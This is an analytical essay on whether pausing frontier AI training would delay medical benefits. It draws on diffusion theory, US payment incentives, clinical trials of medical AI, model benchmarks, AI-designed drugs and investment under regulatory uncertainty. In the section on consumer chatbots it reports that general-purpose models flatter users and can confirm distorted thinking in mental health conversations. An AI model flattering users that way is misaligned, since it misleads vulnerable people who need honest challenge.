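Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, often only after firms have reorganised and laws and habits have changed. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if researchers could make invention arbitrarily fast.

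This argument can be extended to a pause. If much faster invention would bring benefits only slightly sooner, then stopping invention for a while should delay them only slightly, but only as long as the capability overhang lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend a pause, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

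They think AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In an earlier paper they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complex models can fail in ways that testers do not foresee. Their medical example is a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital record software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. A more powerful model trained on the same data could have made the same error.

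Two of the essay's other limits also apply to medicine. Developers need records of real care to improve their products, but privacy rules restrict what hospitals can share. New medical knowledge also requires experiments on people, and the essay argues that society probably will not, and should not, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

Parts of the essay are out of date, especially its judgment that AI had only a modest effect on real software engineering. Programmers have since adopted coding agents very quickly, but clinicians can rarely check results as easily or act without approval. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which argues that the essay understates AI's impact, accepts its points about slow diffusion in safety-critical fields.

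### The uses that pay

In October 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American non-profit that evaluates health technology, published the most detailed recent account of what holds medical AI back. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) describes its findings. The uses that fit the American payment system have spread fastest, and most of them are administrative, such as billing and managing insurance claims. PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, told Owens that administrative tools "are not regulated, and they can make money for the entities that adopt them". Clinical AI faces several obstacles. Standards of evidence are underdeveloped, so buyers cannot tell which tools work. Existing rules leave liability and oversight unclear, and hospitals designed their routines for people to carry out. Perhaps most important, insurers have no good way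 to pay for clinical work done by software.

Most American insurers pay a fee for each service, such as a visit or a procedure. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes, can raise revenue under this system. Insurers pay more for a visit that the notes show to be complex, on a scale that runs up to level 5, and a scribe leaves out less than a tired doctor does. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a group of hospitals where, among established patients, level 5 visits rose by 5% and level 4 visits by 7% after the group introduced a scribe. Revenue rose by an average of $1,004 a month for each clinician, or about $12,000 a year, while PHTI estimates that these tools save each doctor only about two hours a year. The revenue figure comes from one organisation, in a study distributed by the scribe's maker, so the usual gain may well be smaller. But insurers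 at PHTI's workshop also described an immediate rise in billing when hospitals switched such tools on.

Clinics have the opposite incentive when they treat high blood pressure. Fewer than a quarter of American adults with the condition have it under control, according to PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026). Software could read measurements that patients take at home and adjust their medicines between appointments. A clinic that used it well would need fewer appointments and so collect less in fees. Researchers cited in HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026) similarly conclude that most of the efficiency a doctor could gain from clinical AI comes at the expense of reimbursement.

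Insurers could create a fee for each task the software does, but software can do an almost unlimited number of billable tasks at very little cost. ASPE, the US health department's policy research office, warns that paying for technology this way could raise spending when it ought to lower it.

Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, built a programme for high blood pressure around home measurements and treatment algorithms, with pharmacists supervising staff who had no clinical licence. The results were promising, but PHTI reports that the programme was hard to expand, partly because it needed investment and had no lasting source of payment. The programme did not depend on a frontier model, so a better model would not have solved either problem.

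Clinics often don't adopt such tools even when an insurer pays them a fixed sum per patient, which would let them keep the savings, and PHTI gives several reasons. A clinic usually has contracts with many insurers and cannot reorganise its work for only some of its patients. It also has to pay for software and retraining long before it sees any savings, and then cannot easily tell which tool produced them. In a national survey of 276 healthcare organisations with contracts that reward them for controlling costs, only a third had adopted digital tools for treating opioid addiction. Those tools were not necessarily AI, but PHTI expects clinical AI to face many of the same obstacles.

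Much of PHTI's evidence comes from private workshops with senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and investment firms, so it is more informed opinion than measurement. It also covers only one country. A health service that gives hospitals a fixed budget would not cut their income for cancelling appointments, but it would still have to retrain staff and settle who is liable.

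### Adoption and its barriers

Doctors' use of AI has grown quickly. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that 81% of physicians had adopted it, according to *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026). The *2026 health system outlook* from Chartis, a healthcare consultancy, gives a figure of 66% for 2024. These rates count a doctor who uses an AI scribe at every appointment the same as one who occasionally asks a chatbot to summarise a paper, so they are compatible with little use in diagnosis or treatment.

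For hospitals, PHTI bases its statement that scribes are now standard on a survey by Eric Poon, Christy Harris Lemak and colleagues, published in 2025. They approached 67 American non-profit health systems in autumn 2024 and received answers from 43. All 43 were at least developing or testing AI scribes, which is a looser standard than routine use. The survey also asked about the most significant barriers to adoption:

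| Barrier | Share of health systems naming it |
|---|---|
| Immature AI tools | 77% |
| Financial concerns | 47% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 40% |

Regulation came third, which gives some support to the view that settling the rules would not be enough to speed adoption. But the top answer, that tools were "immature", is hard to reconcile with the view that models hardly matter. If respondents meant that the tools made too many mistakes, better models would help, and a pause would delay them. If they meant that the tools fitted badly into hospitals' records and routines, developers could fix that during a pause.

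Models improved greatly over the next two years, but fitting them into hospitals remained difficult. In a Google Cloud survey published in November 2026, nearly 60% of healthcare executives reported problems with integration and deployment (Hughes, 2026, *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*). The report also cites unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity. Google sells cloud services to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in such problems. The two surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show whether integration has become easier, but they suggest that better models alone have not solved the problem.

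Patients' attitudes may also limit adoption. In another survey, patients were open to doctors using AI for administrative work but less enthusiastic about its use in diagnosis (Heath, 2026, *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*). These preferences match the pattern of adoption, though hospitals' finances alone explain that pattern well enough.

### A drug that takes twelve years

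Clinical trials limit how much better models can speed up drug development. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with 5 for discovery and 7 for trials and review. If better models halved discovery time, the total would fall only to 9.5 years, and even instant discovery would leave 7. These illustrative numbers overstate the gain, because trials and review have taken 10.5 years for the average approved drug. With that figure, halving discovery time would shorten the whole process by 16% instead of 21%.

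If a pause kept this better model from drug companies for two years, they would work at the old speed during that time, then do the remaining discovery work twice as fast.

| Discovery work left when the pause begins, at the old speed | Approval without a pause | Approval with a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| None, with trials about to start | Year 7 | Year 7 |
| 1 year | Year 7.5 | Year 8 |
| 2 years | Year 8 | Year 9 |
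| 5 years | Year 9.5 | Year 10.5 |

The pause does not affect which drugs are approved in the first seven years, because those drugs have already left the laboratory. After that, no drug is more than a year late. The delay is shorter than the pause because researchers keep working with existing models. If the model delayed by the pause would have made discovery ten times faster, however, a drug whose discovery began with the pause would be 1.8 years late.

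Long trials postpone this loss but do not reduce it. If trials took three years instead of seven, the same drugs would still be up to a year late, but patients would feel the effect sooner. If trials are the bottleneck, a pause would therefore have little effect on new drugs for several years, but how large the effect would be afterwards remains open.

The pause would not reduce the number of drugs approved each year, even in the long run, if promising drugs were already waiting for trials because there were too few patients, doctors or investors. Any newly discovered drug would have to wait behind them. Drug development probably suffers from both a shortage of promising drugs and a shortage of the means to test them, and the balance may differ from one disease to another.

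The example also leaves out drug quality. If better models doubled the 8% success rate of drugs that enter trials, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long. Delaying such a model by two years would harm patients much more than the table indicates. Amodei's forecast of a tenfold acceleration depends partly on drugs working better.

Hospitals' use of AI seems to be limited more by staff than by the supply of new tools. Suppose a hospital has the staff to introduce three AI tools a year and already has ten waiting. It would lose nothing if an eleventh arrived two years late, unless that tool was better than the ones ahead of it. But a pause also wouldn't give the hospital the staff to introduce a fourth tool each year, which counts against the claim that a pause would speed adoption.

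Changes to payment could also continue without new models. In July 2026 Medicare began ACCESS, a ten-year scheme for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. It pays half at the start and the rest according to patients' results. PHTI reports that more than 150 organisations have joined. Insurers covering 165 million Americans have promised to adopt a similar structure by 2028. A two-year halt to training would not change ACCESS's terms, and could end before some of the insurers had adopted similar ones.

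### Whether better AI would loosen the limits

These limits may exist because AI is still weak. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests two replies that people who expect rapid progress might make. The first is that although earlier technologies forced firms to reorganise around them, a sufficiently capable AI might adapt to the job. The second is that AI might be so useful that people would adopt it despite the barriers, and new companies or lightly regulated countries would overtake cautious ones.

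The reply is most convincing for integration. A capable agent could connect a new tool to a hospital's records, convert data between formats and answer employees' questions, which would remove some of the work that Google's executives complain about. A pause might then prolong the integration problems that are supposed to make models unimportant. This effect would be smaller if existing agents can already do the work, and their success in ordinary programming suggests that they can do a fair amount of it.

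This argument is much less convincing for payment, because the present system can suit AI tools less as they do more on their own. PHTI rates the fit between fee-for-service payment and treatment for high blood pressure as good when doctors do all the work, partial when AI drafts recommendations for a doctor to approve, and poor when AI adjusts the medication on its own.

Something similar has happened with prior authorisation, insurers' advance approval of some treatments. Hospitals use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use AI to assess them. Several participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiplied, and PHTI found no evidence yet that the average cost per claim had fallen. Better models would not remove the underlying disagreement over which procedures need approval. Four large insurers between them require it for more than 5,000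 procedures, but all four require it for only 3% of those.

Liability and trust lie somewhere between these cases. Most AI products for blood pressure still leave decisions to a clinician, and no FDA-cleared product prescribes without oversight, according to PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026). Many health systems are uneasy about removing people from these decisions. A more reliable model might reassure them, but someone would first have to demonstrate its reliability, and participants in that workshop doubted that researchers could run a randomised trial of every version.

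Payment reform would make better models matter more. ACCESS pays relatively little per patient, so the companies that join it have a strong reason to automate. If more insurers copied it, a company with a better model could treat more patients at a profit, and a pause would hold that company back. The case that a pause would change little is therefore strongest while the way Americans pay for health care stays the same.

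### Tools that did not wait

Some medical AI has spread very quickly, which counts against the general claim that medicine is slow to adopt it. Chartis reports that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information and that 27% of American adults use AI for this purpose. It also reports that healthcare is adopting AI at 2.2 times the rate of the wider economy.

AI scribes are easier to reconcile with that claim. They spread because hospitals could earn more under the existing rules, so incentives still determined how quickly hospitals adopted them. They would also keep spreading during a pause. According to PHTI, the hospitals that have not adopted AI tools for documentation and billing are disproportionately small, rural or independent. These hospitals probably need money and technical staff more than a better model.

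Consumer chatbots are an exception because they reach patients directly. A pause would soon hold back improvements in the advice that millions of people receive, though how much patients would lose is less clear. PHTI warns that many people use general-purpose chatbots for mental health support, and that these models flatter users and can confirm distorted thinking that a therapist would challenge. A more advanced model might do this less, but a developer could also reduce the problem by retraining an existing model, which a cap on the largest training runs would allow.

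A pause would probably affect most firms outside medicine sooner, but they may still make little use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They compare this with electric power, which took nearly 40 years to raise productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how their employees worked. A firm that has yet to make such changes could spend much of a two-year pause reorganising around the models it already has.

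## Whether medicine needs better models

The disagreement about a pause starts with how much medical benefit existing models can still provide. Clinical trials are the best evidence on this. Because they are slow, a trial published in 2026 usually tests a model from 2024 or earlier, so any benefit it shows is available without further frontier research. A disappointing trial is harder to interpret, because the model may have given bad advice or people may have ignored good advice. A better model would be the obvious remedy only in the first case.

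### Reading mammograms

The strongest trial evidence for medical AI comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports results from Sweden's MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported reading with the standard method of having two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. In the AI-supported group, a specialised model called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest with the model's help.

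In a trial reviewed by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists using AI software found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 11 fewer cases among 53,000 women in each group, which could easily be chance. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard. AI-supported reading also caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading,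 with no increase in false alarms.

None of the trial's published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that detecting the extra cancers was a benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small tumours grow too slowly to cause harm, so only longer follow-up can settle the question.

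A cap on the largest training runs would not require a halt to improving Transpara, and even a halt might do little harm. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7, which the Swedish trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which matter more because radiologists had missed them, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. Several other AI systems have reached almost the same overall accuracy on Norwegian screening data, so software working alone may be near its limit. A country that still has two radiologists read every mammogram would probably gain more by adopting the old version than a country that already uses it would gain by upgrading.

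In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, software that highlights suspicious tissue during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The trial did not measure how many patients later developed cancer. In a separate before-and-after study, doctors' detection rate without such software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, faster deployment has a drawback that both supporters and opponents of a pause tend to leave out.

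### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a general-purpose model on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal but can overrule it.

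In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 39,849 visits. A group of 108 outside doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

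Much of the improvement depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as colleagues who never saw the alerts. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers, and the gap between the two groups widened. Penda also chose a faster model over cleverer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because advice that arrives after the clinician has explained the treatment is awkward to act on. Korom and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in health AI is "no longer better models".

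In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients recovered better when clinicians had AI support. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

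The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. Its designers chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, a lot to expect from a second opinion on mostly minor illness. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. An average can also hide rare but important successes. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician who credits the tool with prompting her to refer a child who turned out to have a heart defect.

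An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in about 20% and ignored it in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. A better model could have improved little on those alerts, and Penda would have gained more by getting clinicians to act on them. But the sample left out any mistakes that GPT-4o missed, and a stronger model might help with those. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their finding as a benchmark for its time.

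Clinicians with AI did write better notes in this trial, and reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such ratings. Health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patient separately and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. For 59 patients, academic doctors also judged the plans from the written record, and they found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined those 59 patients saw an improvement of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

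In Kano, Nigeria, the model seems to have been part of the problem. About 53% of its recommendations would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, but 35% would have moved it further away, and health workers were only slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. The revised plans added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive. When the researchers gave the model the physician's own description of the patient's symptoms, its advice improved only a little. A stronger model might have done better, although the physician's notes may also have left things out.

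### What patients get from a chatbot

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to filter its advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They gave each of 1,298 people in Britain one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search.

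The models knew far more than their users learned from them:

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

People who used an internet search or their own knowledge named a relevant condition more often than people who used a chatbot. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do next. Participants with chatbots chose the right action in less than 44.2% of cases, while the models alone chose it in 56.3%.

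The first drop in the table came mostly from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. A doctor would have asked for the rest. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Most tests of medical AI skip this information-gathering by giving the model a complete case. The second drop came after the model had mentioned the right answer. The model typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of its suggestions were right, and people were poor at choosing between them.

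A better model could reduce both losses by asking more questions and giving clearer recommendations. But developers could also train an existing model to take a proper history, or build a questionnaire around it, and most proposed pauses would allow that. The models themselves also made mistakes that newer ones probably make less often. For example, when two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

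The participants were not ill and used models available in autumn 2024, so the results may not apply to patients using late-2026 models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better. Some reported failures may also come from how researchers test the models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) retested six newer models on judging how urgently patients need care, and argues that question format accounts for part of their apparent tendency to miss emergencies.

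### Successive general-purpose models

If frontier progress helps medicine, each new general-purpose model should do clinical work better than the last. The broadest recent test, *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran 31 models through 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. Each model had to question a patient, order examinations and record a diagnosis. To pass, it had to get the diagnosis right, ask about every topic the clinician considered essential, take every required action and break none of the case's restrictions.

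| Model | Correct diagnosis | Passed every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 28.8% |

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, which was used in the Kenyan trial, but recent gains are less consistent. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed more cases correctly than GPT-5.4. However, it completed all the required actions in 39% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4, so its overall score was barely higher. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than Opus 5.

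These pass rates probably understate how useful the models are, since a competent doctor might also miss an item on another doctor's list. The diagnosis scores may overstate their usefulness, because another language model played the patient. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. Some of the shortfall comes from the limit on the number of steps rather than from the model. On a sample of 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra passed 28% under the usual limit and 36% with no limit. The sample is small, but developers could still make this kind of gain during a pause.

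Work in patients' records is harder for the models. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The model had to search the record, reach a judgement, place orders or prescriptions and write a note. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32% and its successor, Opus 4.7, completed 29%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of tasks. Its mistakes could come at any stage, so a hospital could not make it safe by having a person check one particular step. This is probably the clearest case in which medicine needs something better than the models of early 2026, whether a new model or better software around an existing one.

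Progress is uneven on other tests too. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which has models audit medical reasoning in health records, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.64, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.69 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.67. Mass General Brigham reports scores from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers found that models were very good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data, but struggled with the open-ended start of a case.

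A pause that began now would therefore probably delay only small improvements in diagnosis from complete information, where the best models already make few mistakes. It could delay much larger improvements in long tasks that a model has to carry out reliably on its own.

### Specialised and general-purpose models

Past results on text tasks give little support to the expectation, among supporters of a narrow pause, that specialised models will keep improving while general ones stand still. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model tuned for medicine, answered 86.5% of a standard set of American licensing-exam questions correctly. Later that year Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4, which had no special medical training, by improving the prompts with a method called Medprompt. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* treats this as evidence that a general model can match or beat one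 fine-tuned for medicine, at least on exams. Current models score higher than both.

General models also outperformed specialised medical tools in a 2026 comparison. A team at NYU Langone Health in New York tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Claude Opus model against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians, as heise online's *Medicine* reports. According to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of exam questions correctly, compared with 89.6% and 88.4% for the specialised tools. In open-ended medical conversations, the general models scored between 77% and 88%, and the specialised tools about 62%. The general models also did better on questions physicians asked in practice.

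The margin on HealthBench, the conversation test, may be exaggerated. OpenAI made the test, and its model scored highest. The exam questions and the conversations are both public, so newer models may have been trained on them. Also, OpenEvidence and UpToDate are meant to find and summarise medical literature, which earns no credit in a test of free conversation. These objections apply less to the physicians' own questions.

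Some evidence favours specialised medical models. In *GastroGPT*, a small proof of concept, experts rated a model customised for gastroenterology at 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, against 5.6 to 7.8 for general models. *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* argues that specialised training makes models more faithful to medical knowledge and that developers will end up combining specialised and general models. But even a good medical model can be far from replacing a clinician. In the simulated psychiatric consultations of *MentalHospital* (2026), medical trainees beat the strongest medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 percentage points across five objective measures, and experienced clinicians beat it by 37.

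Frontier progress seems to help medicine with tasks that involve reading, writing and conversation, so a pause would hold back medical uses as well as chatbots for the general public. These comparisons don't test the guess that a biology model with a frontier-sized budget would far outperform a general one, because the specialised tools had much smaller budgets. They also provide little evidence about work with images and molecules, where a model can learn from mammograms or protein structures without any text.

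### AI-designed drugs

The most advanced AI-designed drugs were developed almost entirely without general-purpose models. For rentosertib, the drug for lung scarring, Insilico used one set of programs to rank possible targets in the body and another, trained on chemical structures, to propose molecules. The company chose its drug candidate well before ChatGPT was released.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has gone further. In December 2025 its owner, the Japanese company Takeda, announced that the drug had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials. Two American companies, Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, designed it with physics simulations that estimate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, and used machine learning to search through more candidates. Some chemists would not call zasocitinib an AI-designed drug. Other programmes have failed. Recursion, another American company,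 used AI to compare images of diseased and treated cells and picked REC-994 for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

These examples cannot show that drug companies have no use for frontier models. Any drug that finished phase 3 in 2025 had to start human trials years earlier, before general models could do much chemistry. If frontier models are improving drug design now, large trials would not prove it until the 2030s.

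Earlier evidence has to come from the laboratory. In 2025 Google described an "AI co-scientist", built on its general model Gemini, that proposed existing drugs as treatments for leukaemia and liver scarring. Some of them worked in cells. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had planned experiments on more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein outside living cells. The work cut the cost of making one test protein by about 40% compared with the best earlier method. Cheaper protein would help many laboratories, but it is not itself a treatment. These results support Amodei's argument that AI can help invent the tools of biology, but they do not yet show that patients will get more or better drugs. They came from general models that a cap on training might have prevented.

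### If a pause had begun in 2024

To see how a pause would affect different uses, suppose governments had halted all training of more capable general-purpose models in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, but had not restricted specialised models.

A pause would not have set back breast screening, because the Swedish trial had already finished enrolling women and its software did not depend on a general model. The drugs rentosertib and zasocitinib were already in human trials, and Penda could still have run both of its studies as it did. Existing models are good enough to be worth deploying for image reading and for simple checks on a clinician's notes. Most of the remaining gains in these uses depend on lowering the barriers to adoption and on whether clinicians act on the advice.

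Better models have clearly improved diagnosis from text, at least in tests. An earlier pause would have left doctors and patients with a model that gets about two-thirds of Fang and colleagues' simulated cases right, while the best models now get nine-tenths. Hospitals would also have no prospect of software that can handle a specialist's request from start to finish, which even the models of 2026 often fail to do.

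It is much less certain that a pause would leave patients in worse health. GPT-4o's good advice did not measurably improve recovery in Kenya, and people in Britain learned little from models that could answer correctly. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians an old or a new model, then follow their patients. It would probably need more patients than the Kenyan trial, because replacing an old model with a new one is likely to make less difference than introducing a model where there was none.

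## How unsettled rules affect investment

Supporters of a pause often assume that investors are waiting to fund applied AI until they know the rules, and that hospitals are waiting to buy it until models stop changing. Economists explain both delays by the option value of waiting, which is what an investor or buyer gains by putting off a costly, irreversible decision until they know more.

### A trial that can wait

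Ben Bernanke used this idea in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) to explain why investment swings so sharply over the business cycle. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed it into a general theory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a clinical trial. The product will be worth $24 million if the government adopts favourable rules and $4 million if it adopts unfavourable ones, and the two are equally likely. Investing now brings an expected profit of $4 million. But the developer could wait a year, see the rules and run the trial only if they are favourable. Waiting gives an even chance of a $14 million profit, which is worth about $6.4 million today at a 10% annual discount rate.

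| Rules | Expected profit from investing now | Expected profit from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled, product worth $24 million or $4 million | $4 million | $6.4 million |
| Settled, product worth $14 million | $4 million | $3.6 million |
| Settled, product worth $9 million | A loss of $1 million | Nothing, since the developer would not invest |

Certainty about the rules helps only when they leave the product worth building. Once the government settles the rules, the developer should start at once if the product is worth $14 million under them, but nobody should run the trial if it is worth $9 million.

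Under Bernanke's test, a developer should invest immediately only if delay would cost more than the expected loss, which is the chance of regretting the investment multiplied by the size of the loss. Delay would cost about $0.6 million, because any profit would arrive a year late. The expected loss is $3 million, a one-in-two chance of losing $6 million, so the developer should wait. The product would have to be worth more than $76 million under favourable rules to change that decision. But raising its value under the unfavourable rules from $4 million to $9 million would be enough. A government that wanted more investment would probably achieve more by ruling out the harshest rules than by promising generous ones.

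Uncertainty also delays investment only if investors expect it to be resolved fairly soon, as Bernanke pointed out in a 1980 draft. In the example, a developer who expected the rules in five years should still wait, but one who expected them in six should invest now. A pause could therefore reduce investment at first. If a government announced a two-year halt to write new rules, developers who had grown used to vague rules would have a new reason to wait, even if the government later missed its deadline.

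Some companies would lose too much by waiting to invest. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the examples of a firm that expects a rival to enter a small market and one whose patent is about to expire. A 40% chance of losing the whole market to a rival within the year would be enough for the developer in the example to invest now. Medical companies also lose patent time by waiting. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* explains that patent terms run from filing, and that device makers in the European Union, unlike makers of medicines, cannot recover the time they spend on a regulator's assessment.

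Pindyck concludes that stability and credibility may encourage investment more than tax incentives or interest rates do. To get the trial started immediately without settling the rules, a government would have to give the developer about $2.4 million, nearly a quarter of the trial's cost, and make the offer expire within the year.

### New kinds of medical device

In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014), Ariel Dora Stern, then an economist at Harvard Business School, looked for effects of unsettled rules in new categories of medical device that the FDA approved between 1977 and 2007, such as coronary stents and silicone breast implants. The first device in a category spent about 34% longer in the approval process than the second, or a little over seven months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern estimated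 that this delay cost the pioneer at least 7% of the product's expected lifetime revenue. Companies short of money seemed to avoid going first, as their share of pioneers was between 25% and 52% lower than their share of later entrants.

Stern blames confusion about evidence more than the novelty of the technology. The FDA was unsure how to assess different kinds of study, and companies were unsure what data to collect. After the agency published guidance on nine kinds of device, later entrants got approval about 40% (6.1 months) faster. Some of that improvement might have come with experience anyway. But if guidance caused even half of it, a regulator could get new medical products approved sooner by publishing guidance, without any pause.

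The findings apply only partly to medical AI. Stern measured review time more directly than investment, and most of the devices were physical products. The first product of its kind can also get a quick review, as LumineticsCore, the eye-screening product, did when the FDA reviewed it in about three months.

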